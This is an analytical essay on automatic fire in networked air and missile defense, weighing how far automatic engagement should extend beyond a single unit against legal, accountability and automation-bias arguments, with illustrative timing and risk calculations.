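The case for automation is weaker when circumstances change. Iran sent about six drones a day at Saudi Arabia in the first ten days of the war, then about 29 a day in the following week, when most were aimed at oil fields and export facilities. Cicurel, writing in late March, wanted the United States to shift its defenses toward Bahrain and the Emirates and away from Qatar and Kuwait. A commander can revise a list of priorities between raids as these things change. But a depot assigned 3 points in the morning may hold 400 evacuated soldiers by evening, and the software will keep treating it as a depot until somebody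 enters the change. Even the simple rule about unpopulated areas works only if someone keeps track of where people are.

The value of saving an interceptor also depends on what the enemy does next and when new stocks will arrive. With about 250 THAAD interceptors left, setting that value requires a judgment about a possible war with China as much as about the current raid. A battery commander has no basis for making it, and a software engineer is even less equipped to. Senior commanders and civilian leaders should set the value and revise it as the war goes on.

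In the Gulf, setting priorities in advance would also require a political agreement. A government would have to accept that software might use its last interceptors to defend a neighbor's port. Isler counts national control over engagements among the main obstacles to his plan. He proposes that allies begin by sharing warnings and tracks, practice delegated authority in peacetime, and connect their fire control later, at first only in a limited area.

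## The case for stopping automatic fire at the local envelope

The opposing view is that a computer should fire by itself only where one unit, under one commander, uses its own radar to defend itself and its neighbors. Beyond that, a person should order each shot, or senior Pentagon officials should at least review the weapon first. Supporters of this limit argue that armed forces accepted automatic fire because a lone crew had no better choice and a mistake was likely to do limited harm, so the permission doesn't carry over to a network if it changes both facts.

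The parts of this argument come from critics who mostly write about autonomous weapons in general. Several of them accept close-in defense, or at least do not object to it.

### What a network does to the five conditions

Defenders needed automatic fire because they had only seconds to act. The other four conditions made it tolerable by making mistakes rarer, less harmful or easier to stop.

The time limit is less strict on a network. A missile that crosses a ship's self-defense zone in 31 seconds needs more than five minutes to cover 100 kilometers. In that time an officer can study a track, ask another unit about it and order a shot. But ballistic missiles are much faster, and a large raid can keep a crew busy for all five minutes.

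A network can still meet the condition that targets are munitions, since commanders can limit its rules to missiles just as a captain can. But it becomes harder to tell what is a missile. A lone ship's rule can rely on heading, which is a weaker clue when there are many sites to defend. An aircraft on a random course 12 nautical miles from a lone ship will pass within 1 nautical mile of it only if its course lies within 4.8 degrees of the direct line to the ship, which is true of about 3 percent of all courses. If the aircraft is instead surrounded by thirty defended sites, each 50 nautical miles away, each site accounts for only 0.6 percent of courses, but together they account for 19 percent. Some of those sites will be airfields, and friendly aircraft will descend toward them to land.

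The small volume of space fails outright. A theater contains airliners, allied jets and towns, and a mistaken shot can reach any of them.

The condition that one crew sees what it shoots at also fails in an engage-on-remote shot, where the firing ship's own radar may not show the target. The composite track that all units share, which supporters of integration can cite in reply, is wrong for every unit if one radar's grid is misaligned, and a launcher crew without a radar has nothing to check it against.

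Whether one commander can still switch the system off depends more on organization than on equipment. The Army could give one officer the power to stop every launcher on an IBCS network, but the order would travel over relays that an enemy will try to jam. If the launchers belong to several countries, each government will probably want its own switch. The condition is therefore less reliably met within one country's forces, and allies can meet it only if they agree on a single commander.

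A network thus reduces the need for automatic fire and makes a mistake more harmful. The argument is strongest for a single cruise missile that the defenders detect early and weakest for a hundred ballistic missiles, against which automatic fire is needed as much as on a lone ship.

### The Red Cross's legal argument

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, sets out its current position in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), an edited version of its 2025 paper of the same title. The rules on attacks also cover defensive fire, because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence." The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC regards the main rules on attacks as customary law, which also binds states that are not party to the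 protocol.

The argument has five steps:

1. The person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which object will set it off, or exactly when and where.
2. The law requires people, not machines, to judge whether an attack is lawful.
3. Since the weapon needs no further decision once it is active, that judgment has to come at activation. The ICRC treats each engagement as an attack that begins at that moment, though it notes that experts disagree.
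4. The commander must therefore ensure that every shot the weapon might fire, throughout the area and the period, will be lawful.
5. This is possible only if the area, the period and the range of possible targets are small enough to foresee.

The first legal rule at stake is distinction, the duty to attack only military targets. Enemy missiles raise little difficulty, because they are military by nature and remain so between activation and shot. The danger is that other objects might also match the automatic firing rule. In the ICRC's example, an attack is indiscriminate if a commander activates a weapon against enemy troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. By the same reasoning, it would be indiscriminate to activate an automatic firing rule across busy air routes without knowing which aircraft might match it.

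Commanders must also take precautions, which means doing everything feasible to verify the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be wrong. Instructions given in advance are not enough on their own. The ICRC argues that the law may require a commander to choose another feasible weapon or method if it would reduce civilian harm by letting a person intervene before the strike. Earlier warning is a main selling point of networks, but it also makes it more feasible for an officer to check the track and harder to justify leaving the officer out. An air defender can answer that feasibility includes military considerations, so a check that lets the missile through isn't feasible.

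The ICRC wants a treaty that limits how long an autonomous weapon stays active, how large an area it covers and how many engagements it may carry out. A rough calculation shows why duration and area matter. Suppose one non-hostile aircraft is flying for every 1,000 square nautical miles, and each has a 1-in-100,000 chance per hour of matching an automatic rule by mistake, perhaps because of a dead transponder or a bad track.

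| Radius the rule covers | Time active | Aircraft-hours exposed | Chance of a wrongful match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 nautical miles (one ship) | 1 hour | 0.7 | 1 in 141,000 |
| 15 nautical miles (one ship) | 24 hours | 17 | 1 in 5,900 |
| 150 nautical miles (network) | 1 hour | 71 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 150 nautical miles (network) | 24 hours | 1,696 | 1 in 59 |

The error rate is invented, but the ratio does not depend on it. Ten times the radius and 24 times the duration produce 2,400 times the exposure. A limit on the number of engagements would stop a faulty rule from firing repeatedly, though it would not prevent the first mistake.

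The legal argument supports limits, but it doesn't put them at the local envelope. A network that fires automatically under a narrow rule for twenty minutes, after the authorities have cleared civil traffic from the sky, might satisfy the ICRC better than a destroyer that leaves Auto-Special on for a week beside a major airport. The ICRC also asks for more than this view needs, because it would confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects. Read strictly, that would rule out Phalanx in a crowded strait, yet the ICRC also cites supervised close-in weapons as evidence that militaries already restrict how they use autonomy. Many of its limits are proposals for new law, and it acknowledges that states disagree about which of them follow from existing rules.

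### Human Rights Watch and the networked clause

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, reviewed the 2023 directive with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The review never mentions the new wording on networks. It quotes the exemption for local defense only as far as "time-critical or saturation attacks", before the clauses that contain the word "networked". It also calls the exempt weapons semi-autonomous, although the exemption covers operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

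The review concludes that such an exception "may be legitimate," and its main concern is weapons that target people. Neither supporters nor opponents of wider automatic fire can therefore cite it as a judgment on the networked clause.

Human Rights Watch discusses two other changes that bear more directly on networks. One is to the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 version defined it as force that results in damage to people or objects the operators did not mean to target, while the 2023 version refers to force *against* them. Human Rights Watch reads this as narrower, though a Pentagon official said the department meant to broaden the term. On the narrower reading, if an interceptor destroys a missile over a city and the debris hits a school, the engagement does not count as unintended, because nobody fired at the school. The change matters more for area defense than for a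 gun that fires a mile or two out to sea.

The directive now also requires designers to keep engagements within the geographic area that commanders intend, an addition that Human Rights Watch welcomes. However, that area can be as large as a theater.

### A norm that nobody debated

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, offer an explanation of how automatic fire can spread with so little argument. They draw on their catalogue of 28 air defense systems: 11 close-in systems, 11 area defense systems and 6 systems for stopping ballistic missiles. At least sixty states have operated these systems. In automatic mode, five of the close-in systems reportedly take only about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it.

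The authors then examine human control in a series of disasters:

- Iran Air Flight 655, which an Aegis cruiser shot down in 1988;
- Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile destroyed over Ukraine in 2014;
- Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian Tor-M1 battery shot down in 2020;
- the British and American jets that Patriot batteries destroyed in 2003.

Bode and Watts argue that each upgrade shifted a little more of the work to the computer. Operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising it, often with only a few seconds to use a veto. Because the changes came one at a time, nobody asked whether the result was acceptable. States came to treat the smaller human role as normal, outside the international talks on autonomous weapons that began in 2014. Even campaigners largely did not challenge air defense systems. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots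 wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control. Bode and Watts call the result an unspoken norm, a shared sense of what is appropriate that nobody has stated or agreed to.

Their evidence for growing automation is better than their evidence for a norm. Much of the catalogue comes from manufacturers' publicity and press reports, and the authors call its entries indicative. They also warn that armed forces may rarely use the automatic modes their equipment offers. The case studies are all failures, so they cannot show how often supervision works. The authors infer that the crew that shot down Flight 752 was probably working in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile to match the system's automatic criteria.

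The word "unspoken" also fits the United States imperfectly, because the Pentagon published its permission in 2012. Bode and Watts themselves report a 1987 US law that requires an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defenses use lethal force. They add that nobody defined the phrase, and cite Hawley's view that in practice a person at the console was enough. The 2023 change fits their account well, because the Pentagon presented it as part of a minor revision.

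But the study only partly supports keeping automatic fire local, because its objections also apply to much local automatic fire. Bode and Watts want operators to understand how the system chooses targets, to know the situation around them and to be able to question the machine's choice. An operator with six seconds can hardly do that. A defender of local automatic fire has to argue that, at close range, tight limits on space and targets make up for the missing deliberation. Bode and Watts reject that argument because they think limits on where and how a weapon operates should not outweigh the quality of the human decision.

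The same researchers have since taken the argument beyond air defense. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, Watts urged a British parliamentary committee to recognize that weapons with automated functions are already in wide use, and announced a companion study of loitering munitions, which wait over an area until they find a target. Bode and Huelss wrote a book on the consequences of autonomous weapons for international relations. In a 2025 paper for HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, Bode cites her 2023 article on two sources of norms, military practice and public deliberation. The exemption for networks involves both, since anyone can read and debate its wording, but commanders will apply it mostly in secret.

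### Who answers for a shared shot?

Suppose an airliner loses electrical power and its transponder goes silent as it descends toward an airport beside an air base. Destroyer A tracks it by radar. Three weeks earlier, officers at coalition headquarters C wrote and activated a rule to engage any fast, silent, descending track that heads for a defended site. The track matches the rule, and a launcher ashore that belongs to country B's army fires an interceptor, which destroys the airliner.

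| Who | What they knew | What they could stop | Their defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar crew on ship A | How reliable the track was | Nothing | They supplied data and did not control the launcher |
| Launcher crew of country B | The label on their screen | This shot, for a few seconds | They had no radar of their own and followed an agreed rule |
| Officers at headquarters C | The rule and the usual air traffic | The rule, at any earlier time | Nobody told them about this aircraft |

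Each defense is reasonable. On a lone Aegis ship, the captain would have approved the rule, commanded the radar crew and controlled the launchers. The coalition has divided those jobs among people who may never have spoken to one another.

The usual reply is that command responsibility already covers shared fires. An artillery observer may direct the guns of another unit, sometimes one from another country, and armies know how to assign responsibility when the shells hit the wrong place. The ICRC leaves accountability outside the scope of its paper, but its account of attacks supports this reply. If an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, the officer who activated the rule at headquarters C launched this attack and remains accountable for judging whether it was lawful.

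However, command responsibility in its strict legal sense fits this case badly. It makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. B's soldiers may not be C's subordinates. An honest mistake is also usually not a crime, so a commander may have no offense to answer for.

The officer's direct responsibility for activating the rule is a better basis for blame. The comparison with artillery holds only in part, because an artillery observer picks out a particular target, while nobody chose the airliner. The officer can be blamed only for what was foreseeable three weeks earlier. Some aircraft will lose its transponder sooner or later, so leaving such a rule active across an open air route looks reckless. If the authorities had closed the route and the pilot had strayed into it, the officer would have a much better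 defense. Whatever the verdict on individuals, country B would still have to answer as a state for what its army did.

Someone would therefore still be responsible. The more serious problem is that nobody who could judge the track also had the power to stop the shot, and a trial or compensation afterward does not repair that. Bode and Watts also find that operators at the bottom of the chain often get blamed for failures in how others designed and organized the system. Here, that would be B's launcher crew, who had the least information.

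A coalition could reduce the responsibility problem by putting one officer in charge of the rule, with direct contact with every radar crew and the power to stop every launcher. A single country can arrange this by issuing an order, but allied governments must agree to let a foreign officer control their weapons. The problem is therefore a serious objection to a coalition's network but only a modest one to a network that one country runs.

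### If "local" never meant a distance

Supporters of wider automation can object that the line at the local envelope is imaginary. The directive has never defined "local" in miles. Aegis captains could already write rules to protect neighboring ships, and 17 of the 28 systems in the Bode and Watts catalogue defend areas or stop ballistic missiles. Russia's S-400, an area defense system, can reportedly respond in about ten seconds and engage 36 targets at once. Israel's Arrow, which protects much of a country, can run automatically in some circumstances.

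This rules out any version of the limit that depends on a fixed distance. It does not show that armed forces accepted automatic fire across whole regions, because a force can have an automatic mode without using it. Aegis crews, for example, normally leave their automatic rules switched off.

A better line would follow from the conditions that a network breaks. Automatic fire would count as local if:

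- the firing unit tracks the target with its own sensors;
- one commander controls those sensors and the launcher, and can stop the shot;
- the rule covers a stated area for a stated time.

Under this definition, a destroyer could fire automatically to protect the carrier it escorts. A destroyer with its own track of a missile could also fire automatically to save another ship behind a headland, which addresses much of what supporters of wider automation complain about. But that ship could not fire automatically on the destroyer's track, even to save itself. An IBCS launcher whose battery had lost its radar would also need a person to order each shot. This is a real drawback, since the Army bought the network partly so that such launchers could keep fighting.

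The definition is stricter than the 2023 directive, so the Pentagon would have to withdraw part of its exemption. It would not have to ban networked automatic fire, because weapons outside the exemption go to senior review. Officials could then ask for test data on the shared tracks and for the name of the officer who can stop the launchers.

Program managers might treat the change as a ban anyway, because no weapon is publicly known to have gone through the review. In wartime, the change could instead have little effect. Human Rights Watch wants the Pentagon to limit waivers of the review for urgent military need, but a commander facing hundreds of missiles could easily claim one.

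## The case for automating everything except the decision to fire

Commanders could avoid the argument over what counts as local by letting no computer fire by itself anywhere. Software would do all the work before the shot, combining the radar data, ranking the threats and matching interceptors to targets. A person would then authorize each engagement or class of engagements.

Automating everything except the decision to fire gives people and software the work that each does better. Only software can compare millions of ways to assign interceptors, but a sailor may remember that a pilot has just reported a dead transponder. This division matches the published IBCS tests, in which the software recommended a weapon and a soldier fired it. Its value depends on whether the operator assesses the track or simply accepts the software's recommendation.

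### What US officials promise

Officials often promise human control in firmer terms than the rules require. When the Pentagon announced new AI tools for battle management in June 2026, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, spoke of "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision," NDTV reports. The targeting doctrine approved that April describes current systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions," and an appendix warns that automation "is not a replacement for human thinking." These statements cover targeting in general, including strikes planned well in advance, and don't say what a crew must do when missiles are on the way.

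Anthropic, an AI company whose tools the Pentagon uses on classified networks, fell out with the department over a similar principle. The company insisted that people should make the final decision to use force, partly because the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Better test results could weaken the reliability argument, but they wouldn't persuade someone who thinks a person should decide however well the machine performs.

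The 1987 law that requires an "affirmative human decision" is narrow. The text Hawley quotes barred federal agencies from supporting systems that let strategic defenses fire without such a decision at ballistic missiles in their boost or post-boost phase, early in flight. Patriot intercepts missiles near the end of their flight, so on its face the law doesn't cover it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require approval of each shot either, and Williams treats automated engagement as a possible use of IBCS.

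### Who may order a shot

US joint doctrine separates three permissions that come before a launch. Identification authority is the right to declare a track friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. Commit authority lets a commander prepare for a shot, for example by sending a fighter toward the track or telling a battery to follow it. Engagement authority is the right to order the shot, and an officer with commit authority doesn't automatically have it.

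The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, starts with engagement authority and normally delegates it to the area air defense commander, who may pass it to regional or sector commanders. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), which explains doctrine but is not authoritative, recommends delegating the authority "to the lowest practical level" that the rules of engagement and the defense plan allow. The services often receive the authority to defend individual bases, including against small drones. A base commander may then use the base's own weapons inside a defined zone around it.

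A senior commander sees more of the campaign and can better judge the political consequences of a mistake, while a battery crew spends less time asking for permission if it can decide for itself. Joint doctrine therefore lets a joint force commander delegate the authority to prepare for a shot but keep the authority to order it, so that a junior headquarters does not accidentally escalate a conflict.

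Air defense units normally operate under what doctrine calls decentralized control. They engage targets under standing rules while a higher headquarters monitors them and intervenes to spread fire across targets or protect friendly aircraft. The crew therefore approves the shot, and the senior commander can only veto it. When an official promises that a person makes the decision, that person may be a lieutenant in a battery rather than the officer responsible for the theater.

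Commanders also control fire through three weapons control orders:

| Order | What a crew may shoot at | What happens to an unidentified track |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Anything that nobody has identified as friendly | The crew may fire |
| Weapons tight | Only tracks identified as hostile | The crew waits for an identification |
| Weapons hold | Only an attacker, in self-defense, or a target that a commander orders it to engage | The crew holds fire unless one of these exceptions applies |

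A friendly jet with a broken transponder is in danger under weapons free and much safer under weapons tight. But weapons tight protects it only if it hasn't been mislabeled as hostile. Joint doctrine allows identification by positive evidence, such as an IFF reply or a visual sighting, and by procedure, which means checking whether an aircraft keeps to its assigned routes and altitudes. An aircraft that breaks the rules may count as hostile even if the pilot is lost. Aegis and Patriot can also assign identities automatically. Doctrine warns that this can lead to attacks on friendly or civilian aircraft, so a human order to fire doesn't remove the risk if software supplied the identity.

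All three orders leave a unit the right to defend itself, but it is less clear whether that right includes defending a neighbor. Under joint doctrine, self-defense includes defending other US forces nearby, but according to the U.S. Air Force paper, the right "may or may not extend to defense of others," depending on a commander's special instructions. On a network, that difference could determine whether a ship may defend another without asking permission. Commanders have also restricted units' right to defend themselves. Hawley reports that after the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, the Air Force barred the batteries from engaging on their own authority, even to protect themselves.

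These rules come from the 2017 edition of the joint doctrine, and some details may have changed. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* refers to a new edition dated April 6, 2023.

Weapons control orders show why approval of a "class" of engagements needs a narrow definition. A commander who declares weapons free has approved shots at every track that nobody has identified as friendly. Normally a crew still looks at each track, but if the launchers are also in automatic mode, nobody has to, and approving the class amounts to approving automatic fire across the area. Supporters of human approval can avoid this by adopting the directive's idea of a specific target group and limiting the group to tracks that an officer can examine before approving the shots.

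### Why approval differs from a veto

When an operator does nothing, a weapon that needs the operator's approval does not fire, but one that the operator can only veto does. The two arrangements give the same result when a capable operator has time to check every track, but they can differ when the operator is busy, distracted or unsure.

Suppose software labels 100 tracks as hostile missiles, but five are friendly aircraft. The operator has time to check a representative sample of 80 tracks and judges each of those correctly.

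| Arrangement | Unchecked tracks | Missiles engaged, out of 95 | Aircraft fired on, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, and the operator approves only checked tracks | The weapon holds | 76 | 0 |
| Veto | The weapon fires | 95 | 1 |
| Approval, but the operator also approves every unchecked track | The weapon fires | 95 | 1 |

Requiring approval spares one aircraft and leaves 19 missiles unengaged. The last row shows that this protection disappears if the operator approves every track he has not had time to check. The result is then the same as with a veto, although the records will show that a person authorized every shot.

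A veto also requires people to watch a machine for long periods without doing anything. Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defense branch, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answers that it is unrealistic to expect such long, unbroken vigilance. Operators who have only been watching are slower to notice a problem and take over, while approving each shot at least keeps them involved.

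Patriot operators can also veto a shot after launch by aborting the interceptor in flight. After the second 2003 shootdown, an Army board recommended reprimanding an officer for not doing so. Hawley thought this unfair because the board already knew what the target was. A last-second veto can leave an operator blamed for a decision he had little chance to correct.

### Automatic fire only against some threats

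Commanders could also require more human action for some types of target than for others. Software might fire at ballistic missiles unless someone stops it, but need a person's approval to fire at any track that could be an aircraft. Hawley takes a similar position on Patriot's automatic mode, which he accepts against ballistic missiles but not against aircraft. He adds that in a large missile raid, operators who distrust the software too much may intervene so often that they cripple it.

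The reasoning comes down to two kinds of harm. Let q be the share of unchecked tracks in a class that are really aircraft, A the harm of firing at an aircraft and M the harm of leaving a missile unengaged. Firing by default does less harm on average when

q × A < (1 − q) × M

If firing at a friendly aircraft is 50 times as bad as leaving one missile unengaged, the break-even value of q is 1/51, or about 2 percent. In the example above, 5 percent of the tracks are aircraft, so the weapon should hold fire. It should fire if only one in 1,000 tracks labeled as ballistic missiles is really an aircraft. A commander who expects chemical warheads would give M a higher value and accept more risk to aircraft.

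This division works best when the classes look different on radar. A short-range ballistic missile can come down at more than a kilometer per second, faster than any fighter flies. Cruise missiles are much harder to distinguish from aircraft, because many fly at the speed of a jet and some change course. A rule requiring approval for "anything that could be an aircraft" would therefore cover most cruise missiles, including the ones that leave a ship the least time to respond.

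The rule also depends on software to put each track in the right class. In the second 2003 shootdown, Patriot batteries were set, with human approval, to fire automatically at ballistic missiles. Radar interference created a false missile track, which led an interceptor to a Navy jet. Commanders can reduce this risk by requiring a second radar to confirm the track before the automatic rule applies, but the batteries would then hold fire when only one radar can see a real missile.

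### How a human check can fail

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because no alarm sounded. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads them to reject good advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the 1988 destruction of Iran Air Flight 655 as an example of aversion. By their account, Aegis correctly identified the airliner as civilian and the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Requiring human approval would not have saved that aircraft, because people made the mistake.

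The best-documented military case of automation bias is the Patriot force of 2003. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, a team from the Army Research Laboratory began examining the crews in early 2004, after Vane had complained of a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation." Hawley, who worked for the laboratory, blames the Army more than the soldiers. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced the crews' experience and training while encouraging them to trust the system without question. Much of the remaining training consisted of fixed drills, so soldiers learned to complete a procedure but had little practice deciding whether it fitted the situation.

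Hawley had warned of this in an unpublished 1992 paper. A warrant officer who helped investigate the shootdowns later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot." The record is impressive, but it comes from Hawley's own account and concerns one weapon in one army. He studied crews after real failures but could not rerun the engagements with better-trained soldiers to see what would have changed.

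### Two experiments on identifying aircraft

Experiments can isolate the effect of a recommendation more cleanly. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

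In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the adviser was well tested or still in training, and whether the advice was correct. Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time.

People with the least AI background, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience, had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. People who got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

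Switching can be reasonable, however. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone that unsure has good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested. The main results show who relies on advice, but not how often relying on it does harm.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring the harm in May 2025, when they repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier 2022 study. The table covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to work out the answer themselves.

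| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 77% | 52% |
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The cadets were about half as likely to follow bad advice. They also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human. A good operator should respond this way, because a system's test record is better evidence of its reliability than the label "AI" is.

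The figures for rejected advice are less convincing. According to the article, they cover trials in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each make 1,180 trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI, which gives about 524 AI trials. The published total of 516 is so close to this that it probably includes trials in which the advice agreed with the cadet. A cadet who kept a correct answer after receiving correct advice may then have been counted as rejecting it, which would greatly exaggerate algorithm aversion.

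The 8.3 percent figure leaves out cadets whose own first answer was already wrong and matched the bad advice, so it does not mean that human approval would stop more than 90 percent of wrong shots. If cadets identified aircraft as accurately in these rounds as in practice, their first answer would have matched the bad advice in about 23 percent of the cases with wrong advice. Including the cadets who switched, nearly a third of those cases would have ended with the wrong answer. A human check can therefore fail often even when automation bias is low, because the person and the software may make the same mistake independently.

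The experiments probably also understate automation bias in a real control room. Participants answered before they saw any advice, whereas an air defense operator usually sees a track that already has a label. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A good air defense network will be right almost every time, so its operators have little reason to expect an error.

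### Whether training, displays or delays can help

Training is the most common answer to automation bias. Hawley wants crews to learn from experience when they can trust the system, and to practice on difficult cases. The Army now includes situations like those of 2003 in its courses and teaches soldiers to question the system's identification of a track. But by 2017 it had not made the training much longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became fully proficient. When tests of new Patriot software did not follow the script, crews continued to make mistakes like those of 2003.

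The cadets' results are encouraging but don't show that training caused them. West Point selects its students, and these cadets were much better at the task from the start. They also volunteered for the study and answered three years after the public sample, when AI tools were more familiar. The cadets remained less prone to bias after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background. But the adjustment cannot separate the effects of training from those of selection, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause. The cadets were also answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, under very different conditions from those facing a tired crew under attack.

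Better displays might make operators check the software more. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and colleagues cite, the most effective designs prompt people to question the software's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An air defense display could show the IFF history and the radars behind a track, then ask the operator to classify it before revealing the software's label. In both aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, but neither experiment tested the reverse order, so the results don't show how much the order helps.

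Neither experiment tested a forced delay between a recommendation and the button that approves it. Patriot commanders improvised something similar after the first shootdown in 2003 by keeping their launchers on standby, which gave them a second look before a battery could fire. Hawley reports that the officer in charge during the second shootdown ordered the launchers to be ready to prepare for a shot. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, that order was enough to make them fire. A delay is useful only if it ends in a separate decision to fire and the crew knows what happens if nobody makes that decision.

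A delay also lets the missile get closer. In ten seconds, a cruise missile flying at 300 meters per second covers 3 kilometers, and a ballistic missile flying at 1.5 kilometers per second covers 15. Commanders could limit the pause to tracks that might be aircraft and end the pause once a missile comes too close, but the operator would then lose the extra time when the pressure was greatest.

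## Does wider detection leave time for human decisions?

One objection to automatic fire across a theater is that a network gives officers time to study a track. The amount of time depends on how far away the defenders first detect the object, and for low-flying missiles, geometry determines that distance.

### The radar horizon

Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything low and far away. From a height h above a sphere of radius R, the horizon is about √(2Rh) away. The air bends the beam slightly downward and extends its reach, which engineers allow for by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is. For an antenna at height h₁ and a target at height h₂, both in meters, the greatest distance in kilometers at which the radar can see the target is

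distance = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Suppose a ship's radar is 20 meters above the sea and a missile flies at 5 meters. The ship can detect it at 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometers. A radar plane at 7,500 meters can detect it at about 366 kilometers. The table shows how long the missile takes to cover those distances at just under the speed of sound and at two and a half times that speed. The heights and speeds are illustrative.

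| Radar | Distance at first detection | Time at 280 meters per second | Time at 850 meters per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the ship | 28 km | 99 seconds | 32 seconds |
| On the plane | 366 km | 22 minutes | 7 minutes |

The plane multiplies the warning time by 13, but only if it is above the ship or closer to the enemy and its radar can pick a small missile out of the echoes from the waves. The weather matters too, and the planning program that Duhon describes accounts for it when estimating how far away a ship's radar can track a low missile.

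### The last moment for a decision

The crew can't spend all of this time thinking. The radar needs several looks to form a firm track, and the interceptor needs time to reach the missile. The time left for a decision is

T = (D − r)/v − r/u − s

where D is the distance at which the radar detects the missile, r is the closest distance at which the crew is willing to intercept it, v is the missile's speed, u is the interceptor's speed, and s is the time needed to form a track and launch. If r is 5 kilometers, u is 1 kilometer per second and s is 10 seconds, the crew has this long to decide:

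| Radar | Missile at 280 meters per second | Missile at 850 meters per second |
|---|---|---|
| On the ship | 66 seconds | 12 seconds |
| On the plane | 21 minutes | 410 seconds, or nearly 7 minutes |

These figures assume that the crew fires once, at the last possible moment. Few captains would choose that, because a miss would leave them with only their close-in weapons. The chance of a second shot was part of the original appeal of shooting beyond the horizon. Zinger and Krill explain that intercepting missiles farther out would allow "time for additional engagements if necessary," but they don't mention giving officers longer to think.

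More shots and longer deliberation compete for the same minutes. For the faster missile, detected by the plane, the trade-off looks like this if the crew needs 10 seconds to check the result of each shot:

| Firing plan | Missile's distance at first launch | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One shot, as late as possible | 9 km | 410 seconds |
| Time for two shots | 33 km | 382 seconds |
| Time for three shots | 76 km | 331 seconds |
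| First intercept at 190 km | 352 km | 7 seconds |

Reserving time for three shots shortens the time for a decision by only 79 seconds. A lone ship couldn't plan for two, because it would have to fire the first when the missile was still 33 kilometers away and below the ship's horizon. But a commander who insists on hitting the missile as far out as possible, with an interceptor that can reach 190 kilometers, has less time to decide than the commander of a lone ship that fires once. In that case, the firing plan rather than the missile's speed rules out a human decision.

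### Thirty missiles at once

A saturation attack uses up the extra time in another way. If 30 missiles appear together and one operator needs 20 seconds to decide on each, the decisions take 600 seconds, or 10 minutes. That fits within the 21 minutes available against the slower missiles but not within the 410 seconds available against the faster ones. The operator would have time to decide on only 20 of the 30 faster missiles.

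| Illustrative arrangement | Time needed | Slower missiles (21 minutes) | Faster missiles (410 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator, one missile at a time | 600 seconds | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Two operators, 15 missiles each | 300 seconds | Fits | Fits |
| One operator, six groups of five, 40 seconds per group | 240 seconds | Fits | Fits |

None of these arrangements would work on a lone ship with 66 seconds, let alone 12.

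A second operator helps only if the two divide the tracks cleanly and neither assumes the other has dealt with a track. Grouping tracks cuts the operator's time on each missile from 20 seconds to 8, which makes a friendly jet in the middle of a group easier to miss. Grouping works best when the missiles obviously belong together, such as when they came from the same launch site and fly in formation.

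The US military has tried group approval with drones. In a five-day test by Africa Command, a person approved an engagement and a swarm of defensive drones launched, according to DroneXL (2026). In research funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, one person managed more than 100 ground and air robots and was overloaded only 3 percent of the time during a demanding experiment, IEEE Spectrum reports. But those people were directing friendly machines, not deciding whether each of 100 unknown objects was a missile.

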